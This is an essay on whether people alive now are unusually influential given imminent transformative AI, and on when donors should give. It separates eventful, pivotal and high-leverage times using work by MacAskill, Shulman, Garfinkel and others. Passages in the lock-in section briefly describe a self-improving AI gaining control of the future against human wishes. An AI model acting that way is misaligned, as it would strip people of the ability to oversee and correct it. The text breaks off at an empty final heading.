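# Eventful times and high-leverage times: what imminent transformative AI shows about the influence of people alive now

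## The hinge of history claim and the choice between acting now and waiting

The hinge of history claim is that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. The phrase comes from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. Progress in artificial intelligence has made a practical question related to the claim more pressing. If a donor believes that AI will transform the world within a few years, does it follow that money spent now does unusual good?

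Some donors are already deciding whether to give now or wait. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Michael Dickens (2026) describes a fund built from startup earnings, which may make up most of a lifetime's giving, and asks what share of it to donate each year. Dickens assumes that money stops mattering after the "singularity", the point at which humans lose control of the pace of AI progress. On that assumption, the sensible plan is to give equal amounts every year until the singularity, but nobody knows when it will happen.

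William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of the effective altruism movement, apparently advises large donors to invest now and hold their money until an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities. Carol N (2026) reports this in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a post for the funding platform Manifund. According to the post, MacAskill's draft estimate was that a large donor might give away 5% of the current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's figure is 30–50%, six to ten times as high, although both sides take an early arrival of transformative AI seriously.

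Three ideas lie behind the dispute, and the oldest is longtermism. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes it, roughly, as the view that making the distant future go better is among the most important moral tasks people now face. The main reason is that the future could be far longer than the past. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares 5,000 years of recorded history with the 200,000 or more still to come if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, and the billion or so for which the Earth should stay habitable. One objection is that the effects of anything done today will fade long before then. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some states of the world, most clearly extinction, last extremely long once entered, so an action that raises the chance of a better lasting state rather than a worse one has effects that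 do not fade.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term for the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The term includes AI that can't match people at everything but could do all the work of human scientists on some epoch-making technology, or take over most of the world's full-time jobs at similar cost. Karnofsky estimated at the time that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving within twenty years. Whether AI counts as transformative depends on the size of the change, not on whether anyone can steer it.

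Lock-in occurs when values, institutions or control become fixed for a very long time. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, uses a definition by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world locks in at some moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that moment and far fewer possibilities remain after it. Society can still change after lock-in. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligence, its government might change a great deal over the following centuries, but which country had become dominant could still matter enormously.

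### Parfit's claim and the two pictures behind it

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that the next few centuries "will be the most important in human history". The better-known version is from the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011): "We live during the hinge of history." Parfit argued there that science and technology had changed the world faster than ever before and would soon give people power to transform themselves and their successors. He thought that if humanity acted wisely for a few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous period and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, reports an even bolder claim from a talk Parfit gave in Oxford in 2015. Parfit said that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, this may also be the critical period in the history of the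 universe, since only humans could start a galaxy-wide civilisation, and they could also "blow it".

These are assertions more than arguments. The only argument MacAskill finds, in the talk, is that many things could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, most simply a large asteroid, so the danger falls once people have spread out. MacAskill points out that asteroids are a poor example. The yearly chance of such a collision is about one in a hundred million, and astronomers have already found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 km across. People who study existential risk worry far more about AI, and a second planet would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

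MacAskill describes two views of history, either of which would give the claim some support. He calls one the Time of Perils, after the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase. In this view, a civilisation invents technology powerful enough to destroy it before it has the wisdom to handle it. For humanity, this period began with nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens will make it worse. The risk drops within a few centuries, once people either become wise enough to handle the technology or settle other worlds.

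This picture makes the present especially influential only if extinction risk is unusually high now. If the risk is high now and will be higher in 2200, then 2200 may matter more. If it stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect, which removes the reason for treating extinction as an astronomical loss. MacAskill adds that people now must also be able to do an unusual amount to reduce the risk. This condition is the most important one for a donor, because a great danger that nobody could reduce would give no one a reason to act.

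The other picture is Value Lock-In. Here a coming technology lets the agents alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely and so control the broad course of everything afterwards. MacAskill associates it above all with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for whom the technology is AI that exceeds human intelligence. The story goes roughly like this:

1. Someone builds an AI able to improve its own intelligence.
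2. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and within perhaps days or weeks it is more capable than the rest of humanity together.
3. It can then do what it wants with the Earth and with whatever resources it can reach in space.
4. If people have managed to align it with human values, those values shape the future. If they have failed, the AI's own goals do.

On either branch, how this one transition goes settles the rest of history.

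Lock-in is a serious possibility even without a single runaway machine. Rulers in the past could not control the distant future because they died, they could not choose the next generation's values, and their institutions drifted once they were gone. Forethought describes ways in which advanced AI could remove each obstacle. A dominant power could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in many places, and reload the original from time to time to check that its successors had kept to their purpose. If Stalin had been able to copy his own mind, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Less dramatically, people who design the minds that come after them may build in the moral opinions of their own time. The essay estimates that the spread of possible outcomes, measured as the variance in the future's value, will shrink by about a third this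 century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. It presents this estimate as a personal judgement, and the estimate falls far short of the claim that a single week will decide the whole future.

AI matters to both the Time of Perils view and the lock-in view. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) develops the Time of Perils view at length, put the total existential risk this century at about one in six, with almost two-thirds of it from misaligned superintelligence. But AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes, is an unusual extinction risk because, as Forethought observes, the AI would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who calls that outcome a disaster is therefore judging one populated future to be worse than another, which is the same kind of judgement that lock-in requires.

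One of the two pictures fits Parfit's words better than the other. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) names Sagan, Bostrom and Ord alongside Parfit as people who hold the view, and stresses that Parfit's hinge is a time when the survival of the species is in doubt. Parfit was also speaking of centuries, while a donor deciding what to do before 2029 needs a claim about a much shorter period.

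### Why acting now needs a reason

For someone who cares about the whole of the long-run future, the starting presumption is to wait. MacAskill argues for this on the grounds that civilisation may last for billions of years, so a delay of two centuries gives up almost none of the future one hopes to affect. Over those two centuries, money invested at 5% a year after inflation would grow about 17,000-fold, turning $1,000 into $17 million in today's money.

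Much of that growth would only keep pace with a richer world, so MacAskill also estimates the fund's growth relative to the world economy. If the return on investment exceeds the economy's growth rate by one percentage point, the fund's share of the economy will be seven times as large after 200 years. Seven is probably a better guide than 17,000 wherever influence depends on having more resources than people with other aims. A sevenfold increase is still a good reason to wait, other things being equal.

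MacAskill counts as investment not only buying shares and bonds but also spending time on increasing the number of people who share one's impartial aims, since they too can act later. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that whole societies could do something similar through a sovereign wealth fund with a longtermist mission, which would pay out whenever a good enough opportunity appeared. A government might misuse such a fund, but they think that a constitutional guarantee would reduce this risk and that compound returns would make up for the remaining risk.

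Whether to pass money on also depends on what the recipient can do with it. MacAskill gives an example that leaves out growth. Suppose the best use of some money today does one unit of good. A later person has a 50% chance of finding a use worth two units and a 50% chance of finding a use worth only half a unit. The average is 1.25, so it is better to pass the money on. If the chance of the better use is only 10%, the average drops to 0.65, and the donor should spend the money now.

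Waiting cannot be right forever, because each generation that waits has less future left to affect. MacAskill accepts that the loss from delay must at some point exceed the gain, but anyone who wants to spend now has to explain why that point has come. The hinge claim, if true, would be one such reason, because opportunities now would be so much better than later ones that even a vastly larger sum could not make up for missing them. There is a case for acting at once only if our own lifetimes offer far more leverage (roughly, the good a person can expect to do with a little more money or work) than the times after our deaths. Even if the present is important, the case for saving stands if the best time to act is a century or a thousand years away.

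Donors who expect transformative AI soon have less to gain from investing their money and giving later. A 5% annual return adds about 28% over five years, so spending now is better if today's opportunities are more than about 28% better than those five years from now, which is a low bar. Long-run growth figures hardly matter to a donor who thinks, like Dickens, that money will be worthless after the singularity. The post *we need unhobbled donors* adds that new organisations take years to earn the trust of policymakers and AI companies, and concludes that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late.

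But 5% may be the wrong return to use. According to Carol N, MacAskill thinks that investments in AI could do extremely well over the next few years, in which case giving now would have to do even more good to beat saving. Carol N agrees about the returns but doubts that they favour saving, because future donors who expect transformative AI already own AI investments. The total money available for giving will therefore grow even faster, and a donor who waits will hold a shrinking share of it. The donor may also be wrong about when transformative AI will arrive. Ord, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, says that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away. He still wants preparation to begin now, with a mix of work that would be useful whether it arrives next year or after 2040.

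MacAskill's opinions have changed considerably. In the 2020 paper he judged the hinge claim quite unlikely, partly because any one generation out of so many starts with a tiny chance of being the most influential. By 2025 he was telling 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he took seriously the prospect of human-level AI within three to five years. He said the next five or ten years were special because investment in AI was going from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. If Carol N reports him correctly, he nonetheless wants large donors to keep most of their money for now. These views are consistent, because a period can be special as a whole and still offer its best opportunities some years after it begins.

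Even a good forecast of when transformative AI will arrive does not show what a person can achieve with a dollar or a year of work. Many people would nevertheless find it natural to infer that because transformative AI is near, this is the decisive time, and so people alive now have great influence. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) instead treats the probability that AI arrives early and the good that a given strategy would do in that case as separate quantities, each needing its own estimate.

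## Eventful, pivotal and high-leverage times told apart

People who call this the decisive time in history may mean that it is eventful, pivotal or high-leverage. A time is eventful if very large changes happen in it, whatever causes them. It is pivotal if the long-run future could still settle in more than one way. It is high-leverage if people living then have high leverage. Leverage is the expected long-run good that a given person at a given time can do with one more unit of resources, such as a dollar or an hour of work, spent directly rather than invested for later.

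Evidence that transformative AI will arrive soon is evidence of an eventful era, but a donor needs further premises to conclude that the era is also high-leverage. If AI were to transform the world in the 2030s but things would turn out much the same whatever anyone did, that decade would be among the most eventful ever without being pivotal. If things could turn out wonderfully or terribly, but nobody could tell which present actions made the good outcome more likely, the decade would be pivotal, but an extra dollar would still do no good in expectation.

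### The argument that AI is a big deal

The researcher Ben Garfinkel, in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at a 2018 effective altruism conference in London, set out an argument that many people in the audience probably found natural. It has three premises:

1. The future matters most. An action whose effects carry forward to later generations is probably more pressing, morally, than one that affects only the world today.
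2. Technology will probably make the future very different, just as it has made the present very different from the world of a thousand years ago.
3. AI stands out among the technologies likely to cause especially large changes.

The conclusion is that working on AI is a very good way to have leverage over the future.

Garfinkel largely agrees with the premises. He thinks it is at least physically possible to build machines that can do everything people can, and that a world with them would look very different from ours. He objects to the last step. The first premise is about why lasting changes matter, and the second and third are about how much will change. None of them is about whether someone who works on AI can affect how it turns out.

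Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all transformed the world, but it is very hard to think of anything a person could have done early in their development that would have had a lasting and foreseeably good effect. People often compare AI to the industrial revolution to convey how much is at stake. Garfinkel uses the same comparison to question how much people can do. He imagines an Englishman in 1780 who wants industry to go well, in a way that would foreseeably benefit the world today. All three premises hold for him, with industrial machinery in place of AI: the future mattered, technology was going to change it, and few technologies would change it more. Yet it is not at all clear that he could have done much.

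"Not clear" is weaker than "impossible", and the example depends on how much of industrialisation was still undecided in 1780. The turning points that writers of counterfactual history choose provide some indirect evidence. Collins (2004), in *The Uses of Counter-Factual History*, cites Brian Lowe's count of 500 books in the genre. About a third imagine a different result in a battle or war and a quarter a different election or political decision, while only 7% depend on whether a particular technology was invented. Collins, a sociologist, remarks that nobody seems to think there would be no modern economy if Thomas Newcomen, who built an early steam engine, had never lived. Historians know too much about inventions that several people made independently, and about competition between firms, to find that believable. This evidence concerns what writers find plausible, so it does not prove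 that industrialisation was inevitable, but it does favour Garfinkel's reading.

In a dissenting view, the historical sociologist Jack Goldstone has argued that the industrial revolution depended on the wind in the English Channel in November 1688. In his account, if the wind had changed, William of Orange's fleet would not have reached England, Parliament would not have become dominant, and the political freedom behind English science and business would have disappeared. Collins doubts that broad historical processes are so easy to stop. But if Goldstone is right, the pivotal moment came roughly a century before the eventful era, and nobody in 1688 could have known what depended on the wind.

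Garfinkel says that long-term importance is perhaps necessary for leverage but certainly not sufficient. On Garfinkel's account, someone looking for leverage has to find something that "could go one way or the other" and whose result is likely to last, for foreseeable good or ill, far into the future. This suggests that the argument lacks the premises that AI's development is still open, that its result will last, and that people now can tell which direction is better and push that way.

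Garfinkel looked for the missing premises in three places. The first was war, since countries will probably compete over AI's military and economic uses, and rapid shifts in power may make conflict between great powers more likely. He thought these worries deserved far more research than they had received, but noted that even a war that was mid-sized by historical standards might make little difference to the very long run. The second was the lock-in of decisions about AI, which he had doubts about. The third was a catastrophic accident, in which a runaway AI pursues a simple goal in ways its makers never intended. Garfinkel questioned whether one system would leap far ahead of the others. He also pointed out that machine learning researchers usually choose a goal or a kind of feedback before a system becomes capable, rather than giving a goal to a system that is already capable.

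He did not think any of these objections was decisive, and he was fairly optimistic about AI work. He saw no sure way to improve the long-run future in any other field, and he estimated that fewer than a hundred people were then working on AI safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind. He was objecting to the inference from AI's importance, and a person can reject that inference and still conclude, on other grounds, that AI is the best thing to work on.

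### Openness and the ability to use it

When MacAskill first published his case against the hinge of history claim, in 2019, he admitted that his phrase "most influential" combined how pivotal a moment is with how much people can do about it. He thought the present might be pivotal, but that people might be so bad at predicting the consequences of their actions, or so unsure which values are right, that they should save their money for better-informed successors. On his definition, such a time would not be exceptionally influential.

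The bundle is useful to a donor, who needs to know how much good the money will do, all things considered. In his later paper, MacAskill ties it to a model by Philip Trammell of when philanthropists should spend. The good that spending does at some time depends on the amount spent (x), on how quickly the returns diminish (η), and on a scale factor for the opportunities available then (h). In the form that economists generally use, where η is not equal to 1,

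good done = h × x^(1−η) / (1−η).

One more dollar does h × x^(−η) of good, where h is the quality of the opportunities, x is total spending, and η is the rate at which the opportunities run out. The value of that dollar rises with h and falls as x grows. If η is 0.5, doubling total spending raises the total good done by about 41%, while doubling h doubles it. The formula has no term for how much the world is changing, so an eventful era matters to the donor only if it changes h or η.

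It is a mistake, however, to bundle the two ideas when weighing evidence. A forecast that AI will soon be able to do most scientific research might be evidence that the present is pivotal. But it does not help anyone work out which policies or research projects would improve the outcome. If events will move too fast for people to understand, the forecast could even be a reason to doubt that they can work this out.

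Karnofsky made a similar distinction in 2021 in *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on his blog, Cold Takes. He wrote, "I don't just mean that significant events are going to occur." He also meant that people living in this century could have a huge effect on huge numbers of people to come if they can understand the situation well enough to find actions that help, which he called a big "if".

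His reason was that informed people disagree about which actions help and which do harm. Some worry most about developing advanced AI too hastily, and want countries to cooperate and AI companies to slow down. Others care most about who develops it first, and may want to speed up work in the countries or companies they trust. Each group may see the other's favourite projects as dangerous. The choice between them depends partly on how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents gave less than a 5% chance that failure to do this would drastically reduce the value of the future, and others gave more than 95%. A donor who cannot tell which group is right may have very little leverage, even if the century is as important as Karnofsky thinks.

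Karnofsky gave rough odds for the importance of this century, assuming that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress arrives before 2100. He thought there was at least an even chance that this is the most important century for humanity, because it would be our best opportunity to shape a future in which humans as we know them are no longer the main force. He put the chance that it is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy at 25% or more, since that would require enough of the future to be locked in before the century ends. Both figures already assume that the technology arrives, so he was treating the century's importance as a separate question from whether it would be eventful.

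### Critical junctures

Historical institutionalism, a school of political science that explains institutions by how past choices constrain later ones, uses the term "critical juncture" for a moment when the outcome is still open. Capoccia and Kelemen complained in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007) that most of their colleagues used the term casually, often for any period of upheaval. They defined a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than before or afterwards to affect the outcome of interest. "Short" means short compared with what follows, so a decade could be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome the following year.

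This definition doesn't require change. If people seriously considered a reform, could have adopted it, and narrowly rejected it, the period was a critical juncture even though the old institution survived. Capoccia and Kelemen call such cases near misses, and they warn that scholars who study only the moments that ended in change will misjudge its causes. In earlier work, Capoccia had helped to show which decisions mattered by comparing European democracies that collapsed between the world wars with others that survived a crisis.

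A critical juncture is also always specific to some institution or outcome. A revolution may leave a country's courts or schools almost untouched, and one institution may reach a turning point while everything around it is stable. Similarly, the same few years could be a critical juncture for who controls AI but not for whether it arrives.

Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish a critical juncture from a tipping point, at which a cause that has been building up for a long time passes a threshold and produces rapid change. Somebody might have been able to prevent the change just beforehand, but its probability had been rising steadily, so there was no brief period in which choices mattered much more than usual. The years of greatest change therefore need not be the years in which choices have the most effect. If transformative AI arrives mainly because computing power and investment have been growing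 for decades, its arrival may be a tipping point, even if it looks like a dramatic turning point to people living through it.

Scholars dispute how much anyone's choices matter, even at a critical juncture. *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia's later survey of the field, describes some who put more weight on earlier conditions. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson define a critical juncture as a major event that disrupts the balance of power in a society. They argue that countries then diverge because the shock magnifies small existing differences between them. On that view, an outside observer who knew the differences might have predicted much of the result.

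Capoccia replies that favourable conditions often exist for a long time without producing anything. He cites Thomas Ertman's analysis of Britain's Reform Act of 1832. Ordinary people and members of the elite had been demanding parliamentary reform since the mid-eighteenth century. Their demands grew louder in hard times and quieter in prosperity or national emergency, and for decades they failed. Ertman credits the eventual success to a series of political decisions between 1827 and 1835, especially those of Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington. The example shows that background conditions did not determine when reform would come. They may still have made reform inevitable, and over very long periods, whether it would come matters more than when.

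A choice may also be open to only a few people. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Small chance events soon lead everyone to drive on the same side. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in real history governments often made the choice. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread it across much of Europe. Even while the side of the road was still undecided, a cart driver in Lyon had almost no influence over it.

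A critical juncture is much closer to a pivotal time than to a time of high leverage, because the people making the decisions have a large effect on what happens but may have no idea which option is better in the long run. The concept of a pivotal time is broader in one respect, since the future can also depend on chance rather than on anyone's choice.

### Testing the definitions on cases

Five cases, some real and some imaginary, show how the three properties combine.

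| Case | Are very large changes under way? | Could the long-run future go more than one way? | Does the person have leverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Englishman in 1780 who wants industry to go well | Yes | Unclear | Probably little |
| A hunter-gatherer who could shape all later history but cannot know it | No | Yes | Almost none |
| Someone in 1910 who knows what Hitler will do and could steer him away from politics | Not yet | Yes, if the effects last | Yes, even if they never use it |
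| Anyone facing a high risk of extinction that nobody can reduce | Possibly | Yes, by chance | None over that risk |
| Stanislav Petrov on duty in September 1983 | No | Disputed | High, if a warning might have led to war |

The hunter-gatherer is MacAskill's example of somebody who lives at a pivotal time without being influential. Giving this person more food or helpers would not have improved the distant future in expectation, because they had no way of knowing what was at stake. MacAskill uses a calculation about the value of information to show how knowledge affects leverage. Suppose that you and somebody else face the same options, and that a unit of resources does one unit of good if its owner makes the right decision and none otherwise. If you have a 60% chance of deciding correctly and the other person has an 80% chance, the resources do 0.6 units of good in expectation if you keep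 them and 0.8 if you pass them on. You should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units of good to transfer them.

The donor uses their own probabilities in this calculation. MacAskill suggests thinking of other people, "somewhat cold-heartedly", as machines for turning resources into good outcomes, and judging for oneself how well each of them would do it. Leverage depends on expected effects, and people never know for certain which times are pivotal. They can therefore have leverage over something that later turns out to have been settled all along, as long as there was good reason to think it might be open.

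In the 1910 case, someone knows what Hitler will go on to do and has a chance to discourage him from entering politics, but decides not to. MacAskill counts this person as highly influential, although they did not change the course of history. Leverage depends on what a person could have done, so the fact that people failed to shape the outcome of an earlier upheaval does not prove they lacked leverage, since they may have wasted it.

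The 1910 case also depends on impossible foresight. A real acquaintance of the young Hitler would have had no reason to think his choice of career mattered to the world. Without foreknowledge, the acquaintance is in the same position as the hunter-gatherer. Much of the apparent leverage in history comes from knowing what happened next.

The outcome of an extinction risk can be uncertain even when nobody can reduce the risk. If an asteroid had been heading towards Earth in 1600 with an even chance of hitting it, humanity's whole future would have depended on the result, but nobody then could have detected the asteroid, let alone deflected it. This case fails MacAskill's condition that people must be able to reduce the danger. It would not be a critical juncture by Capoccia and Kelemen's definition either, because no choice could affect the outcome. A 50% risk that nobody can change gives a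 donor less reason to act than a 5% risk that a good research programme could cut to 4%.

Petrov's case is the hardest to classify. He was a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces when the early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. According to the National Security Archive, he decided that the report was false, partly on a gut feeling and partly because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as launches. No attack came and nothing changed, so if the moment was pivotal, it was as a near miss.

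How close the false alarm came to causing a nuclear war is uncertain. Chatham House argues that it could very easily have done so, because the two countries deeply distrusted each other and kept their arsenals close to hair-trigger alert. But Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that Soviet leaders, not Petrov, would have decided whether to launch a counter-strike. The arms control specialist Pavel Podvig, writing for his research project Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), warns that some close calls were much closer than others and that the popular story of this one may not be quite right. He thinks it unlikely that Petrov prevented a strike single-handedly.

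Capoccia and Kelemen's method is to work out who would have made the decision, which options they really had, and how close they came to choosing another. Petrov's own account covers only the first step. The rest depends on what his superiors and the Soviet leadership would have done with a warning of five missiles, which is what Podvig's doubts are about. Those doubts lower Petrov's leverage but don't remove it. If there was even a 2% chance that passing on the warning as genuine would have led to war, his decision changed the probability of nuclear war by two percentage points, far more than almost anyone else has ever been able to. If civilisation would probably have recovered from such a war, his leverage over the long-run future was smaller than that figure suggests.

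### Does every century shape all the later ones?

One could object that every century is pivotal. Whatever people did in the thirteenth century affected everything that came after it, including who was born, and people at any time can break with the course the past seems to have set for them. On this view, a century in which transformative AI arrives is not special.

The objection is right that all periods have lasting effects, but people can have lasting effects without being able to steer them. A medieval farmer who postponed a wedding by a month probably changed the identity of everyone descended from the couple. Nobody could have predicted whether the delay would make the world better or worse, so the farmer had no leverage over the distant future. The claim about leverage is also a comparison between times, so it could be true even if every century has some influence.

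Karnofsky accepts that many periods could be called the most important. The first bacteria arguably lived in the most important five billion years, the period that would produce complex animals. Someone in the Scientific Revolution might have claimed to live in the most important millennium. If digital people run the world in 2080, one of them might claim the most important decade, and more advanced digital people might later claim the most important day. He says that all these claims could be right, which makes sense because a short period can lie inside a longer one and change may keep speeding up. But a donor who takes the example of digital people seriously has reason to wonder whether the best time to act will be that later decade or day.

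Many apparent turning points also matter less as time passes. Collins surveyed how political borders have changed and estimates that shifts in the economic strength and population of states take 30 to 50 years to alter political structures. He suggests that a single event can divert the larger pattern for about that long. If the Romans had won the battle of the Teutoburg Forest in 9 AD, their empire might have lasted another 30 to 50 years in that region, but it would still have been fighting ever further from home at ever greater expense. If Germany had won the Battle of Britain, the effects would have dominated the years from 1940 to about 1980 and then faded. Collins compares such an event to a single autumn storm, because if that storm does not blow the leaves off the tree, another will.

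If Collins is right, even the person in 1910 might have prevented an enormous amount of suffering without changing the world of the year 3000 much. But his estimate is a rule of thumb, mainly about states and borders. It also relies on forces that have worn down every empire so far, such as military overstretch, struggles within the elite and crises over who will succeed a ruler. Those forces could not act after extinction, and an AI system that enforced a ruler's wishes indefinitely could prevent succession crises. The fading of past turning points is therefore good evidence that most centuries were not pivotal for the very long run, but much weaker evidence about a century in which people could build such a system.

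## The influence of an era and the influence of one person in it

An era can matter a great deal for the future even if each person alive in it has little influence. In 2019, MacAskill gave the example that the 20th century may have mattered more than the 17th, but a single altruist might have been able to do more in the 17th because only about a fifth as many people were alive then. If everyone alive in a century had an equal share in shaping the future, the 20th century would have to matter five times as much as the 17th for each person to have as much influence as someone in the 17th.

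Averages can also mislead donors, who need to know what the next dollar would do. One reader of MacAskill's essay imagined a future century in which people create a single world authority that protects good values and largely prevents existential catastrophe for all time. Concern for the long run is so common in that century that donors have already funded every project worth doing. The century would determine more of the future than almost any other, but an extra dollar given then would achieve very little.

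### From times to person-times

People alive at the same time also differ in how much they can influence the future. MacAskill gives the example of a farmer in the Central African Republic. Even if this is the most influential time ever because some people now have opportunities to protect the long-run future, the farmer does not have those opportunities.

He therefore replaces times with "person-times", meaning a particular person at a particular time. The opportunities, the amount spent and the rate of diminishing returns in Trammell's model would each have a separate value for every person-time, so the model could be used to work out who should have the money as well as when they should spend it. A donor with poor opportunities might do best to give the money to somebody else alive today, without waiting.

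Returns usually diminish with total spending on a problem, not only with one person's spending. Someone who gives their first $1,000 to a cause that already has $1 billion is adding to that billion, so their own spending is a poor guide to how much good the gift will do.

Living in a small population isn't enough to give someone leverage either. Another participant in the 2019 discussion wondered whether the most influential people lived when there were very few humans. By one disputed estimate, the native peoples of the Americas before 1492 descended from only about 70 people who crossed from Asia, and any one of the 70 might have determined whether the group survived.

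But the same participant then suggested a better test, comparing what such a person did with what they would have done if they had cared about the distant future. Helping to hunt a bison made a big difference compared with staying behind, but someone devoted to distant generations would have joined the same hunt, so their concern for the future would have added almost nothing.

### Shulman's case for earlier times

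In a 2019 reply to MacAskill, Carl Shulman argued that the influence of one unit of resources in a given era depends on the size of the population, the chance that lock-in will happen in that era, and how well altruists can see and affect it, given how many others are already trying.

Population growth reduces each person's share of influence. Shulman compared a civilisation confined to the solar system with a later one that had spread between galaxies and had billions of times as many people. If the solar-system era had only a 1% chance of lock-in, the later era's chance could be at most 100%. That is a hundred times higher, which is far too little to offset a population billions of times larger.

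Another participant pointed out that the size of a population matters only relative to the number of people in its future. If every generation, past and future, were ten times smaller, each person would control ten times the share of the world's resources, but the future they affected would contain a tenth as many people, so the two effects would cancel out. They don't cancel in MacAskill's comparison of the 17th and 20th centuries, because people in both centuries had roughly the same vast future ahead of them.

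Shulman expected the chance of lock-in to depend more on technology than on the date. It is low while nobody has the means to end civilisation or fix its course, and it rises as those means become attainable. It then falls again through pre-emption, because later generations have nothing left to decide once an earlier one has locked in the future or ended civilisation.

He illustrated pre-emption with a one-in-a-thousand chance of lock-in each year. At that rate, the probability that the future is still open falls to 37% after 1,000 years, about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 years, and practically zero after a million. Someone living then can therefore expect to have almost no influence over the long run, unless the yearly chance of lock-in was far lower for most of the time before them.

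Both considerations favour early eras, but only those in which lock-in was a real possibility and at least a few people cared about the long run. Shulman's argument therefore doesn't imply that the Stone Age was the best time to be an altruist.

Shulman's remaining point was that one more unit of resources usually does less good once other people have taken the best opportunities. The campaign that eradicated smallpox did far more good for its cost than the projects available in today's busier field of global health. He argued that founding a field such as AI safety or population ethics likewise does much more good per person than making it 1% larger once it has developed.

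He compared this with investment, where an asset can offer unusually high returns only until investors widely recognise its value. If everyone had the right values and knew how to act on them, extra resources for the long-run future would be "gilding the lily".

Shulman concluded that 1960 was quite plausibly a much better time than the present for one more altruist to reduce long-run risks directly, because that person could have helped build the relevant fields while they were nearly empty. He thought this held even without hindsight about how soon AI or advanced biological weapons would arrive. Alan Turing, John von Neumann and other computing pioneers had already discussed machine intelligence and global disaster, and many of the scientists who feared nuclear weapons also worried about germ warfare. If Shulman is right, influence per person fell during decades in which AI became far more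 important.

### MacAskill's answers

MacAskill accepted that population and pre-emption were powerful considerations that he should have included, but he disagreed about how widely they applied. A small population is no advantage if there is nothing to influence or nobody knows how. If people could steer the long-run future no better than chance until they had computers the size of solar systems, the most influential people would belong to an enormous civilisation in the distant future.

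Shulman replied that he was talking about expected influence. A lottery ticket can be a bad investment even if it turns out to be worth millions. He thought the chances of a decisive event in the two eras of space settlement were probably within a few factors of ten of each other, while the populations differed by far more.

Shulman's argument is the stronger one when the present is compared with a galactic civilisation, but it matters much less to a donor choosing between giving this year and giving in ten years. The world's population will hardly change in that time, but the number of people working on a problem could grow many times over, and so could knowledge of how to solve it.

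MacAskill partly changed his view about 1960. He had written that an altruist a few decades ago would not have thought of the risks from AI, but after reading about early discussions of them, he said this was too strong and probably wrong. He still didn't know whether he would have chosen AI as the problem to work on if he had lived in the 1950s. Even in the late 1980s, the Foresight Institute, a group of idealistic futurists, concentrated on nanotechnology.

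In his later chapter, MacAskill still argues that people can do more good now than in 1970. He says that people could do little about misaligned AI decades ago, and that only the recent success of deep learning has shown what technical safety work should look like. This is a good reason to doubt the value of AI safety research in 1960. It applies less well to biological weapons, where Shulman thought arms control could have been much more effective than it was.

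MacAskill agreed that founding a field is better than enlarging one, but he expected later generations to have new fields to found. He also doubted that returns always diminish from the start. Most projects have fixed costs and work better at a certain size, so the tenth person to join may add more than the first.

The long run could also become neglected again. If concern for it has died out 150 years from now, a fund set up today would be almost the only money devoted to it, and MacAskill thought that even a small chance of this might justify saving. Shulman agreed that donors should insure against a collapse in other people's giving, but added that the savings have to survive whatever causes the collapse. A small donor's fund would survive a large donor's change of mind, but probably not a nuclear war.

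The two largely agreed about the present. MacAskill said that concern for the long-run future is now very rare but not entirely absent, and that this was a good argument that people today are unusually influential. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, a commentary on his chapter, uses the same idea to make high influence less surprising, since if longtermism becomes popular, today's longtermists will be among the few who ever held the view while it was so rare.

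The chapter also notes that civilisation occupies a single planet and is tiny compared with what it may become, so a given amount of resources is an unusually large share of the total. MacAskill thinks that this should greatly raise anyone's estimate of how influential people are today. He adds that humanity may remain mostly on Earth for tens of thousands of years, in which case people in many later centuries would have much the same advantage.

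MacAskill's chapter mentions pre-emption only in a footnote. He accounts for it in the discount rate of Trammell's model, which reduces the value of everything that happens later, so he doesn't include it in the influentialness of a time. *Some initial thoughts* calls this odd, since the chapter hardly uses the model elsewhere.

Suppose a dollar would do one unit of good now, and one unit a century from now if the future is still open, but there is a 50% chance that it will have closed by then. The two times are equally influential if the risk of closure is counted in the discount rate, but the present is twice as influential if the risk is counted in the measure of influence. The donor should act the same way under either method, because the later dollar is worth half a unit in both, but whether the hinge of history claim is true could depend on which method people use.

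### When the stakes and the number of people both grow

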